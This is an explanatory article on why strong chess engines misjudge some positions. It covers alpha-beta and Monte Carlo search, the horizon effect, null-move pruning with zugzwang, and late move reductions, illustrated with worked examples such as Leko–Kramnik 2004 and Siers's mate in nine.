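# Why strong chess engines miss certain positions, and what this shows about superhuman AI systems

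## How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move, usually with a score that estimates which side is better and by how much. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match. Today a free engine on an old laptop is stronger than any human. These engines still misjudge some positions that an ordinary club player can understand. Their errors matter outside chess because chess is one of the few fields where machines have been far better than humans long enough for people to collect their mistakes and trace the causes. Most of the causes lie in how an engine chooses its move.

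### The game tree and minimax

Each legal move in a chess position leads to a new position with its own legal replies, and so on until every line ends in checkmate or a draw. This branching structure is called the game tree. One move by one player is a *ply*, so two plies make a full move.

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position has an exact value: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described how a machine could in principle find that value by following every line to its end and working backward. He also calculated that this search would take far too long for any machine to finish. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about $10^{120}$ variations. A computer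 that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

An engine therefore stops after a limited number of plies, the search *depth*, and estimates how good the resulting positions are. It does this with an *evaluation function*, a formula or neural network that scores a position without looking further ahead. Positive scores favour White and negative scores favour Black.

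The engine uses these estimates to choose a move by assuming that each side will pick what is best for itself, a method called *minimax*. Shannon's example has three moves for White and three replies to each. In the version below, the lowest number in each row comes from Shannon, and the other six are arbitrary.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
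| A | +1, +4, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +5 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +6 | −6 |

Black moves second and chooses the lowest score in the row. White expects this and chooses A, the row whose lowest score is highest. White cannot get the +6 under C, the highest score in the table, because Black would choose a lower-scoring reply. A deeper search works back from the last ply to the first in the same way, taking the lowest score when Black is to move and the highest when White is.

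### Alpha-beta search

The engine can skip much of this work. Suppose it has found that A is worth +1, and the first reply it tries to B scores −7. B is then worth at most −7 to White, which is worse than A. The other two replies to B cannot change White's choice, whatever they score, so the engine skips them. This is called a cut-off. The same thing happens at C once the engine finds the reply that scores −6. The engine arrives at the same move with the same value after scoring five positions instead of nine.

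*Alpha-beta search* is minimax with these cut-offs. It is named after the two bounds it tracks, which are the best results each side has secured so far. How many positions it avoids scoring depends on the order in which the engine tries the moves. If the engine had tried B, then C, then A, each row would have been better than the last, so it would have made no cut-offs and scored all nine positions.

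Chess has about 35 moves per position on average, according to Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*. With $b$ moves per position and a depth of $d$ plies, plain minimax must score $b^d$ positions. Marsland also gives the minimum for alpha-beta, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved. If the engine always tries the best move first, it scores

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

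positions, where the brackets round $d/2$ up and down. For the small tree above this is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For larger trees it is on the order of $b^{d/2}$, so ideal ordering lets an engine search about twice as deep for the same effort. The next table works this out for 35 moves per position and a machine that scores 500 million positions a second, roughly what the fastest hardware now manages.

| Depth in plies | Plain minimax | Time | Alpha-beta, ideal order | Time |
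|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 3 milliseconds | 2,449 | a few microseconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 75 minutes | 3 million | 6 milliseconds |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 214 years | 3.7 billion | 7 seconds |
| 16 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 320 million years | 4.5 trillion | 2.5 hours |

Even with this enormous saving, an engine cannot search to the end of the game from most positions. Halving the exponent of Shannon's $10^{120}$ leaves $10^{60}$, which would take the same machine more than $10^{43}$ years to search. The engine therefore has to rely on estimates to choose a move in most positions.

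### What the score means

Shannon also wrote down a sample evaluation function, which in a slightly shorter notation reads:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\Delta M + \dots$$

Each $\Delta$ means White's number minus Black's. $K$, $Q$, $R$, $B$, $N$ and $P$ count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and $M$ is the number of legal moves. If White has a rook against a bishop and a pawn, the material score is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. If Black also has five more legal moves, the total falls to +0.5. Shannon wrote that rules of this kind hold only statistically, and that one could probably find a counterexample to any of them.

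He also noted that when White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, a count made between the two captures misleadingly puts White a queen ahead. Engines deal with this by playing out captures and other forcing moves at the end of each line until the position is quiet, and only then applying the evaluation function. Marsland calls this extra stage quiescence search.

Engines report scores in pawns or *centipawns* (hundredths of a pawn), though these units no longer measure material. Stockfish, the open-source engine widely considered the strongest, now scales its output so that +1.00 corresponds to a 50 per cent chance of winning. Its developers fitted that scale to games in which Stockfish played itself at about a minute per side. A score of 0.00 means equal winning chances and, at this level, an almost certain draw. The score is therefore a forecast for a game between two equally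 strong engines, and a human who takes over the better side may find the win much harder or much easier than it would be for an engine.

For decades programmers wrote evaluation functions by hand, adding terms to formulas like Shannon's and tuning the weights. In August 2020, Stockfish adopted a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a design that came from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network takes basic facts about the position as input and was trained on the engine's own scores for millions of positions after a search of moderate depth. The network learned to estimate the result of such a search without running one.

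An ordinary move takes one piece off one square and puts it on another, so only two of the network's inputs change, and the engine can adjust its previous calculation instead of starting afresh. The network was still slower than the handwritten formula. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) reports that it halved the engine's speed, from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million. Stockfish nevertheless played better with the network, because evaluating the end of each line more accurately helped more than searching twice as many lines. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest.

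Stockfish 16.1 later removed the handwritten evaluation, which made the engine harder to inspect. A programmer could look up why the old formula gave a rook 5 points, but the network computes its score from learned weights, so nobody can trace a wrong score to a faulty line of code.

An engine doesn't need to estimate the result of a position with few pieces if it has access to a *tablebase*, which stores the exact result of every such position. Programs build tablebases by working backward from checkmate. Shannon considered a similar dictionary that would list the correct move for every possible chess position, but dismissed it because there are roughly $10^{43}$ of them. With a tablebase, an engine can stop searching a line as soon as it reaches a stored position. Stockfish scores these wins as 200 minus 0.01 for each ply needed to reach the stored position, so 199.50 means that it can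 force a position the tablebase lists as won in 50 plies. Researchers also use tablebases to check an engine's evaluations.

### Two families of engine

Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta engine, searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on until its time runs out. It uses the results of each search to decide which moves to try first in the next. Its small neural network runs in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor, so the engine can evaluate a huge number of positions. The final score comes from a single position at the end of the line that the engine calculates as best play for both sides. If the evaluation function is wrong about that position, the engine's score is wrong too.

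AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, and its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero use *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) with a much larger network. For each position, the network produces a value, which predicts the result of the game, and a *policy prior*, which gives a probability for every legal move before any search. At each step, the search follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a new position, which it adds to the tree. It then uses the network's value for that position to update the average for every move along the path. A move's *visits* are the number of times the search has tried it, and a formula that combines the policy prior with the results so far determines where the next visit goes. The network starts out random and learns by *self-play*. The program plays games against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict both the results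 and the moves that the search visited most.

In early 2021, by cp4space's figures, Leela examined about 40,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 50 million, so each of its evaluations had to be far more useful. Leela's networks have since become strong even without search. *Chessformer*, by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), describes a new Leela network with 191 million parameters and tests it on 10,000 chess puzzles. The network solved 93.5 per cent of them by playing the move with the highest policy prior. In the remaining 650 or so, the move it ranked highest was a mistake that a search would have had to correct.

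The families are also linked through training. Stockfish 18's networks were trained on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, and its successor continued the practice on a larger scale. Errors in Leela's evaluations could therefore carry over to Stockfish, so agreement between the two engines is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated programs.

### Why "brute force" is only partly right

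Chess engines search selectively, although they are often said to win by brute force and can examine hundreds of millions of positions a second. Stockfish's developers estimate that an engine that examined every move would reach a depth of 8 plies, perhaps 10. In practice, Stockfish reports depths of 30, 40 or 50. Alpha-beta cut-offs account for only part of the difference.

The rest comes from *pruning*, which drops a move from the search, and *reduction*, which searches it to less than the full depth. Null-move pruning and late move reductions are well-known examples. Stockfish also extends some lines, such as those with checks, beyond the full depth. The number an engine displays is a *nominal depth*, because many lines end well before it and a few run past it.

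The developers report that in version 15.1, at high depths, the search tree was about as large as if the engine had examined 1.5 moves per ply, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal. With 35 legal moves per position, alpha-beta with ideal ordering would still need the equivalent of about six, the square root of 35. Over 50 plies, a tree with 1.5 moves per ply has about 640 million positions, which the fastest machines can search in a second or two, while the smallest possible alpha-beta tree over all 35 moves would have about $10^{39}$. The engine saves some of this work by remembering positions it has already reached by another route, but it saves most of it by guessing that moves are bad without checking them properly.

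An alpha-beta cut-off provably leaves the result of the search unchanged, but pruning on a guess carries no such guarantee. Marsland wrote in 1986 that pruning on guesses was generally unreliable and that programmers should avoid it. Engine developers did it anyway, and their engines became much stronger, because the guesses are nearly always right and the computation saved is used to search deeper. MCTS engines are selective from the start, since a move with a low policy prior may get few visits or none.

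### How strong the best engines are

Players and engines are compared on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17 in its developers' tests. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 57 per cent of the available points in a match. Stockfish 18 also won four times as many game pairs (two games from the same opening with colours reversed) as it lost. Stockfish 19 then added up to 44 more Elo points. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) lists the release under 5 September.

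Nobody can say precisely how far this is above the best humans. Stockfish 15.1 is rated above 4000 on some lists, while the strongest people are around 3000 at most, but those lists rate engines against other engines, and the two scales aren't calibrated to each other. To calibrate them, a human would have to play Stockfish until they had at least a handful of draws and wins, which Stockfish's developers consider close to impossible.

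Leela is close enough to Stockfish in strength to beat it occasionally. Monroe and colleagues played the new network against an older Leela network in three matches of 2,000 games, at different speeds, and found the new one 105 to 112 Elo stronger. Versions of Leela with networks of the new type also won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, an online competition for programs, including the knockout Cup 11, where Leela beat Stockfish in the final. Monroe and colleagues still describe Stockfish as the engine generally considered strongest.

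These ratings are all averages over thousands of games, mostly from ordinary positions. An engine can gain 46 points and still play very badly in a type of position that rarely comes up in the test games.

### Three kinds of failure

When people say that an engine "fails" in a position, they can mean at least three different things.

The engine may play a wrong move. In the earlier example of White's three moves, if the evaluation function scored the −7 position under B as +3, the lowest score in that row would be +2. B would then look better than A, and White would play into a lost position because one of the nine estimates was wrong. The same would happen if the engine pruned that reply by mistake. Strictly speaking, a chess move is wrong only if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that lowers the evaluation by 40 centipawns without changing the true result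 is not wrong in this sense.

An engine can choose the right move even when its score is wrong. Adding 3 to all nine numbers makes the rows worth +4, −4 and −3. White still correctly plays A, but the score is three pawns too high. Similarly, an engine can shuffle its pieces for fifty moves in a dead drawn position, showing a large advantage throughout, without making an error. The wrong score does little harm in that position, but it does harm earlier if it leads the engine to give up a real win for that draw. It also misleads anyone who uses the engine to find out who is winning.

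An engine may also find the right move too late. A checkmate in five moves is nine plies deep, and a search that skipped nothing would find it at depth 9. Stockfish's developers acknowledge that their engine misses some short mates until it reaches much higher depths, because it has discarded the move that starts them. Given more time, it returns to that move and finds the mate. The delay is a failure in a game with seconds per move, where the engine plays a wrong move, but not for an analyst who can leave it running overnight. Any claim that an engine cannot solve a position therefore needs to include the version, the hardware and the search time or depth.

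## The horizon effect: what lies beyond the search depth

An engine that stops searching at a certain depth scores each line as if the game ended there. If Black wins a piece one ply later, the score doesn't reflect that loss. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, called such errors the *horizon effect* in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). He traced them to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for ending the search.

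In his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), Berliner distinguished two forms of the horizon effect. In the *negative* horizon effect, a program pushes an unavoidable loss beyond its search depth, then scores the position as if it had avoided the loss. In the *positive* horizon effect, a program takes a gain now that would have been worth more later. Other programmers had reported the negative form since the 1950s but largely overlooked the positive one.

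### The trapped bishop

In Berliner's main example, a black pawn on b5 attacks a white bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then pushes another pawn from c5 to c4, leaving the bishop no safe square. In chess notation this is 1.Bb3 c4, where B stands for the bishop and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An *x* marks a capture and a plus sign marks a check.

Suppose material starts level, a bishop is worth 3, a rook 5 and a pawn 1, and White gets nothing in return for the bishop. The engine searches three plies and then plays out any captures. The table shows the lines that matter for its first two moves.

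| Decision | Line searched | Engine's score | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 1.Bb3 c4 2.any move | −3 | −3 |
| Move 1 | 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 | −1 | −4 |
| Move 2 | 2.Bb3 c4 3.any move | −4 | −4 |
| Move 2 | 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3 | −3 | −6 |

If the bishop retreats at once, the engine finds that Black will capture it. If White first pushes a pawn to e5, the pawn attacks a black knight, and Black's best reply is to take it. The bishop then retreats on the third ply, where the search ends, so the engine doesn't consider Black's pawn move to c4 on the fourth. The engine scores this line as the loss of one pawn and plays it.

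A move later the threat is back, and the engine delays it the same way. It gives up a rook for a bishop on d7, which loses another 2 points and again pushes the loss of its own bishop beyond the search depth. White now stands to lose 6 points, instead of the 3 it would have lost by giving up the bishop at the start. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

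### Gains taken too soon

The positive form can be just as damaging. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn on d6 that is two squares from becoming a queen. If White pushes the pawn to d7, Black has to give up a knight for it. A three-ply search finds this line and plays it, for a net gain of 2 points. White must then give checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult.

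White could instead have moved the bishop to e5 and then to d4, which Black can't prevent. Black then couldn't give up the knight for the pawn, which would become a queen for a net gain of 8 points. But this takes two bishop moves and two pawn moves, so White can't promote before the seventh ply. Berliner wrote that even a five-ply search could hardly be blamed for missing this. He thought the program lacked the knowledge that a gain it had found might be available later in a better form.

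A program can also count a gain that it won't get to keep. In a third position, White would like to put a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away with a pawn as soon as it arrives. A five-ply search picks a line in which White trades a pair of pawns, then a pair of rooks, and moves the knight to e5 on the last ply. The evaluation function rewards White for the knight's position because Black's pawn move falls outside the search. By the time the search reaches that move, White has already traded the pawns and can't undo the trade.

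### Quiescence search

The most basic defence against the horizon effect is quiescence search, which plays out captures at the end of each line. It works as follows:

1. The engine evaluates the position at the end of the line. The player to move may keep this score, since nobody is obliged to capture.
2. It tries the captures available to that player. After each one, the opponent has the same choice between stopping and capturing.
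3. It works back from the end of each sequence by minimax, as in the main search.

In an example from the Chessprogramming wiki's *Quiescence Search*, the last ply of a line is a queen taking a pawn that another pawn protects. If the queen is White's, Black can stop there, leaving White at +1, or recapture, leaving White at −8. Black recaptures, so the line is worth −8 to White. Quiescence search always ends because each capture removes a piece, and there are only 30 pieces besides the kings.

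Quiescence search fails on the trapped bishop because Black traps it with a quiet move. When the bishop stands on b3 at the end of the search, Black has no capture that wins it, so the engine looks no further. Berliner attributed this kind of failure to the program having two stages with different rules about which moves to consider. If the program can postpone the critical move from the main search to the quiescence search, which ignores quiet moves, its score improves even though its position has got worse.

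Some programs also try a few checks and threats in quiescence search. Marsland and Björnsson, in *Variable Depth Search*, mention early checks and forks, where one piece attacks two at once. But an engine can't include every quiet move, because quiescence search would then become an ordinary search and need its own stopping point.

Berliner's remedy was to use the same rules in both stages and keep the tree small in some other way. His program CAPS-II tried to work out what each move was meant to achieve, and considered only 1.5 to 3 moves per position. It regularly looked 10 plies ahead when the best programs managed 5. It solved tactical problems that they couldn't, but Berliner conceded that it played whole games badly.

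### Search extensions

Programmers had more success with *extensions*, which search selected lines beyond the normal depth. An early version came from Richard Greenblatt, whose program was the first to play in human tournaments. Whenever the search found a new best line, it went two plies further to check whether the line was still good. This saves White from the first mistake in the bishop example, because searching two plies past 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 reaches Black's move to c4, and quiescence search then finds the capture. Berliner pointed out that the method still misses any threat that takes two moves to carry out.

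Checks need special treatment because the opponent has to answer them. Hyatt (2006), in *What is horizon effect?*, describes a player whose queen is trapped and who keeps giving check until the search runs out. At a depth of six plies, three checks and three replies end the search with the queen still on the board, so the engine scores it as safe. A check extension adds one ply for every check. Three checks and their replies then use a net three plies, and the player would need six checks to hide the loss.

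Other extensions apply when a player has only one legal move, or when one move is much better than all the alternatives (a singular extension). Programmers also have to limit how far a line can be extended, because otherwise a series of endless checks would keep the search going forever.

Marsland and Björnsson measured the benefit of extensions in Chinese chess, a related game, using a program called Abyss'99 and 50 test positions. At a depth of 8 plies, the program solved 64 per cent of the positions without extensions. When it extended checks and forced replies, it solved 86 per cent in about twice the time. With both extensions it solved 68 per cent at a depth of only 6 plies, so extending selected lines helped more than searching every line two plies deeper. They found much less support for singular extensions, which had shown little benefit in games between computers.

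None of this helps with a slow plan. In one of Berliner's endgames, White wins easily by walking the king around the edge of the position, through a3, to attack Black's undefended pawns. The walk involves no captures or checks, and Black's replies aren't forced, so nothing triggers an extension. A five-ply search can't reach the end of the walk. The programs of 1974 would have moved the king to the most central square available, because the evaluation function rewarded that, and then had to move it away again because they found no better move.

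### Leko against Kramnik, 2004

The horizon effect often comes up in connection with a game from the 2004 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik, the defending champion, and Peter Leko. The match was level after seven games. In the eighth, Kramnik had White and played quickly from his home preparation, while Leko used up most of his time. The critical moves were

22.axb5 Bd3 23.Qf2 Re2 24.Qxe2 Bxe2 25.bxa6 Qd3!

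Kramnik gave up his queen for a rook. In return he had seven pawns against four, and his pawn on a6 was two moves from becoming a queen. By Shannon's piece values, he was only one point behind before Leko's last move, which won the game.

The New York Sun's *Homework* gives the main line after 25...Qd3 as 26.a7 Qe3+ 27.Kg2 Bxf3+ 28.Nxf3 Qe2+ 29.Kg1 Ng4 30.a8=Q+ Kg7. White now has a new queen and is nine points ahead in material, but Black checkmates with 31.Qxc6 Qf2+ 32.Kh1 Qf1+ 33.Ng1 Nf2. Counting from the position after 25.bxa6, the new queen appears on the tenth ply and the checkmate comes on the seventeenth. Black prepares the mate with a quiet move, 29...Ng4, so a quiescence search limited to captures would miss it if the engine's main search stopped just before that move.

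Kramnik chose 26.Kf2 instead. Leko replied 26...Bxf3 27.Nxf3 Ne4+ 28.Ke1 Nxc3 29.bxc3 Qxc3+ 30.Kf2 Qxa1, and Kramnik resigned two moves later. He won the last game to tie the match, which was enough to keep his title.

Accounts of what had gone wrong differ. The New York Sun reported that computer analysis had shown White to be winning and that the position was too complicated for a computer. The article doesn't name a program or give a search time or score. ChessBase's *Game 8* (2004), published on the day of the game, reports that the engine Fritz found the refutation in 20 seconds. Fritz at first misjudged the line in which White gets a new queen, but corrected its evaluation within minutes.

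This made it hard to understand how a world champion's team could have missed the move. Mathias Feist, one of Fritz's programmers, suggested that the team might have stopped their analysis before 25.bxa6, or even before 24.Qxe2. The moves in between were forced and easy to take for granted, but they used up search depth. An engine that started three plies earlier would have had to search 20 plies instead of 17 to reach the checkmate.

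Kramnik gave a simpler explanation for his loss in an interview after the match, recorded in *What did Vladimir say?* (Vasiliev, 2004). His team had analysed a different 22nd move. They found 22.axb5 just before leaving for the game and had no time to study it. At the board Kramnik did notice 25...Qd3, but he wrongly assumed that the computer had already checked it and that he therefore couldn't be losing. His version is more credible than the newspaper annotator's because he was there. The horizon effect shows up only in Fritz's brief confusion over the new queen.

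Engines today seem to have no trouble with the position, though the evidence is informal. It comes from viewers' comments under a video by the chess commentator agadmator, agadmator's *Invisible to Engines* (2018). One viewer reported that Stockfish 10 found 25...Qd3 immediately, and another that Stockfish 12 found it too. Neither gave the hardware or the search time, but the reports are plausible, given that Fritz needed only 20 seconds in 2004. Anyone with an engine can repeat the test by pasting in the position after 25.bxa6, written here in FEN, the standard notation for recording a position as a line of text:

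`6k1/5p1p/P1pb1nq1/6p1/3P4/1BP2PP1/1P1Nb2P/R1B3K1 b - - 0 25`

### Why more depth moves the horizon but doesn't remove it

Faster computers have pushed the horizon much further back, but each extra ply multiplies the work. With 35 legal moves per position, alpha-beta search with ideal move ordering takes about six times as long for each additional ply, so a machine a thousand times faster would gain about four plies. If the tree grows by only 1.5 moves per ply, as Stockfish's developers report for their engine, the same machine would gain about 17. In both cases the search still stops at some depth and doesn't count an event one ply beyond it.

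Extra depth does make the negative horizon effect rarer, because the engine has to give up more material to keep delaying the loss. In the bishop example, a five-ply search could hide the loss only by giving up the pawn and also trading the rook for a bishop. Together these lose 3 points, exactly as much as losing the bishop straight away, so the engine would gain nothing by delaying. As the search gets deeper, the material given up in delays soon exceeds the loss they are meant to hide.

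Errors at the end of a very long line also do less damage. Mediocre Chess, a guide by the developer of a small engine, points out that the first move rarely forces a mistake 20 plies away. The engine has many chances to change its plan as the mistake comes within its search depth. This reasoning fails when the first move can't be undone, as with a pawn move or an exchange that throws away a win.

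Search also fails when delay does no harm. If neither side can make progress, an engine can move its pieces back and forth and still evaluate itself as ahead at every depth it can reach. The fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, so the draw can be 100 plies away, beyond the engine's search. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura used this to beat the engine Rybka.

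Berliner underestimated how far depth alone would take chess programs. He thought a master has to look at least 14 plies ahead about once a game, and he concluded that programs of the usual design could never search that deep. In a 1992 passage quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, Marsland still called delaying moves an unresolved defect. Five years later Deep Blue beat the world champion with a deep alpha-beta search. Berliner was right that such programs would always have a horizon, but it was by then too distant for most human opponents to exploit.

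The crude errors of the early programs have disappeared. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 article, shows how easily people could provoke them. In one position, White can take a Black knight stuck in a corner, but Black's pawns would then win the game. Friedel, playing White, moved his king away instead. The CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer of the time, then gave up two pawns to delay the capture that White had just declined to make, and the game was a draw.

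In another of his positions, Black wins easily by giving up a rook, but many programs sacrificed four pawns to save it and only drew. Friedel reports that current engines find a forced checkmate there within a second or two. To recreate the old mistake for his readers, he limited a browser-based engine to a thousandth of a second per move, but it still won.

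## How pruning and reduced depth hide a good move

An engine can also miss a move whose benefit appears within the depth it reports. In *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2002) gave their research engine, Genesis, 434 positions in which the side to move can force checkmate in four moves. Such a mate takes seven plies, and Genesis searched to a depth of eight. It missed 49 of the mates when it used a common pruning method at its usual setting, and one when it used the same method at its most cautious setting.

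These mates were not beyond the nominal depth. Genesis missed them because it had stopped short in the lines that led to them.

### Null-move pruning

The method in that test assumes that having the move is an advantage. The engine lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid, so the opponent moves twice in a row. If the side that passed still has a good enough position, the engine assumes that a real move would do at least as well and doesn't search for one.

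"Well enough" refers to one of the two bounds in alpha-beta search. *Alpha* is the best result the side to move has already secured elsewhere in the tree. *Beta* is the most its opponent will allow, because the opponent has another line that holds it to that score. A position worth beta or more produces a cut-off. With $d$ plies left, null-move pruning tests for this as follows:

1. The side to move passes. The engine skips the test if that side is in check or if the previous ply was also a pass.
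2. The engine searches the resulting position to a depth of $d - 1 - R$. In 2002 most programs set the extra reduction $R$ to at least 2.
3. If the score is still at least beta, the engine cuts off the position without trying a single real move. Otherwise it searches the real moves as usual.

Null-move pruning greatly reduces the number of positions an engine searches. In 138 test positions searched to 10 plies, Genesis examined 11 billion positions with $R = 1$, 1.9 billion with $R = 2$ and 0.9 billion with $R = 3$. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu noted that programs that prune on guesses had won every World Computer Chess Championship since 1992, and that null-move pruning was the most popular method.

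Null-move pruning can make an engine miss a forced mate. Suppose White has a mate in four and the engine searches eight plies. After White's first move, seven plies remain, and the engine tests whether Black could safely pass. White may still need three more moves to give mate, which takes five plies. With a depth reduction of $R = 1$, the test search gets five plies, but with $R = 2$ it gets only four and misses the mate. If Black has enough material, the engine then concludes that White's first move achieved nothing.

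### When passing would be best

A deeper test search would have found those mates. It doesn't help in *zugzwang*, where having to move is a disadvantage and the assumption behind the method is false. The simplest case has only four pieces:

`8/8/8/4pK2/3kP3/8/8/8`

White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. Each king attacks the enemy pawn and defends its own. Neither pawn can move, so the side to move must step away with its king, which loses the pawn and eventually the game.

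Suppose Black can either enter this position with White to move or take a draw in another line. Beta is then 0 for White. With five plies left and $R = 2$, the test search has two plies, which is enough to see a pawn fall:

| White's choice | Next moves | Material for White | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (the null-move test) | Black's king moves, Kxe5 | +1 | White would win |
| Any legal move | White's king moves, ...Kxe4 | −1 | Black wins |

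The test returns +1, which is above beta, so the engine stops searching the position and treats it as good for White. Black therefore takes the draw and misses a forced win. Searching deeper makes this worse, because a deeper test search shows more clearly that White wins after passing.

Engines normally avoid this mistake by checking that the side to move has something besides a king and pawns before trying a null move, as a contributor points out in *Null Move Beta=0*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess. Stockfish's source code includes this check. Zugzwang is common in pawn endings and rare when there are more pieces on the board, so the check prevents the mistake in most cases.

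It doesn't catch a position that Uri Blass posted in 2014 in TalkChess' *fixing the null move search "bug"*:

`8/8/8/2p5/1pp5/brpp4/1pprp2P/qnkbK3 w - - 0 1`

White has only a king and a pawn on h2 against Black's queen, two rooks, two bishops, a knight and eight pawns. But Black's pieces are so tightly packed that only the queen can move, back and forth between a1 and a2. White advances the pawn, promotes it to a knight and gives checkmate on b3 at move 15. The knight has to reach b3 when the queen is on a1, because from a2 the queen could capture it. White gets the timing right by starting with 1.h3 instead of 1.h4.

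Just before the mate, Black's queen guards b3 from a2, but Black has to move and the queen must leave. The null-move test lets Black pass, so the queen stays where it is and Black appears safe. Engines often turn this test off in pawn endings, but Black has too many pieces here for that rule to apply. The engine DiscoCheck played 1.h4, which only draws. GNU Chess found the win very quickly, but couldn't find it at all after a contributor switched off one of the engine's safeguards.

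That safeguard is *verification search*. Before an engine accepts the result of a null-move test, it searches the real moves to a reduced depth. In David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's version, when a test with $R = 3$ reaches beta, the engine reduces the remaining depth by one ply and searches on, using ordinary null-move pruning further down the tree. If no real move reaches beta, then passing was better than any legal move. The engine has detected a zugzwang and searches the position again at the original depth.

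With verification, Genesis found 431 of the 434 mates in four. It found 340 of the 353 mates in five, up from 292 with plain pruning at $R = 2$. It also examined fewer positions in most of the larger tests. In a 100-game match against the plain version, it scored 68.5 points.

Other developers had less success with verification. A contributor to TalkChess' *Null-moves and zugzwang* ran tests of 40,000 games and reported partway through that nothing had beaten plain null-move pruning. Another tester on TalkChess concluded that most forms of verification slightly hurt results, but added that they matter more against humans, who may lock the pawns on purpose to confuse the engine. The Genesis match is weaker evidence for verification than its score suggests, because the two versions also used different values of $R$. Verification clearly helps an engine solve chess problems, but zugzwang with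 many pieces on the board is so rare that verification may not be worth the extra work in games.

In a 2025 copy of its code, Stockfish verifies a null-move cut-off only when at least 16 plies remain. Its reduction, a third of the remaining depth plus 5 to 11 plies, is also much larger than the one used in 2002. With 30 plies left, the test search goes 9 to 15 plies deep, and the verification search goes no deeper. Stockfish can still miss a zugzwang that takes more plies than that to become apparent.

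### Late move reductions

Alpha-beta search relies on trying the most promising moves first. *Late move reductions* also use that order to decide how deeply to search each move. If the ordering is good, a move far down the list is unlikely to be the best one, so the engine first searches it to a reduced depth. It searches the move again to full depth only if the result beats alpha.

In Stockfish the size of the reduction depends on the remaining depth and on how many moves the engine has already tried, and it is smaller for moves that have done well elsewhere in the search. The anonymous *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development* gives these reductions a success rate of 88 or 97 per cent, depending on the type of position in the tree. It doesn't explain how these rates were measured, so they are only a rough indication.

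Engines have trouble with positions where the best move looks bad. In one chess study, which Lichess users discussed in *Why is Stockfish unable to solve this relatively easy study?*, White wins by giving up first a rook and then the queen. One user's laptop still found the first sacrifice at depth 25, in less than four seconds.

A single reduction delays the engine only briefly, but in a solution with many quiet moves the engine can make one at every step, and each reduction leaves less depth for all the moves after it. A mate in nine takes 17 plies. If the engine reduces each of the attacker's first eight moves by three plies, it loses 24 plies and needs a nominal depth of 41 to reach the mate.

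### Siers's mate in nine

Theodor Siers published a problem of this kind in the magazine *Die Schwalbe* in 1935. White wants to checkmate by capturing on e7 with the bishop. Black's knight prevents this by jumping between b4, where it blocks the bishop, and d5 or c6, where it guards e7. When the knight is on d5, White would like to play the bishop to c5 as a waiting move, which would force Black to move the knight and allow the mate. But Black escapes as long as the knight can move away with check, or with a check soon to follow.

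White solves this by walking the king along the whole first rank, from a1 to h1. A knight on d5 or c6 can't give check there on its next move. The solution is

1.Kb1 Nd5 2.Kc1 Nb4 3.Kd1 Nd5 4.Ke1 Nb4 5.Kf1 Nd5 6.Kg1 Nb4 7.Kh1 Nd5 8.Bc5

followed by any knight move and 9.Bxe7 mate.

Wong (2018), in *Stockfish and a modern classic more-mover*, tested Stockfish 8 on a chess problem. After a few minutes the engine found a forced mate in 13 moves, starting with a rook capture. After a couple of hours it switched to the correct first move but followed it with a wrong one, which mates only on move 12. Popeye, which solves chess problems by checking every variation, solved it in less than eight minutes. Wong then played the first few moves of the solution himself and let Stockfish continue. It found the rest only when five moves remained, so it was missing a mate in six, which is only 11 plies deep.

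A year later, Wong (2019), in *Stockfish and another modern classic more-mover*, gave Stockfish 10 an hour for each version of the problem. It solved the positions with six and seven moves left but not those with eight or nine. Wong had also switched from a website to a program installed on his computer, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the newer engine. The article also describes a 1984 mate in seven by Vladimir Nikitin that Stockfish 10 failed to solve. White has to spend the first four moves protecting the king before using the knight to give mate.

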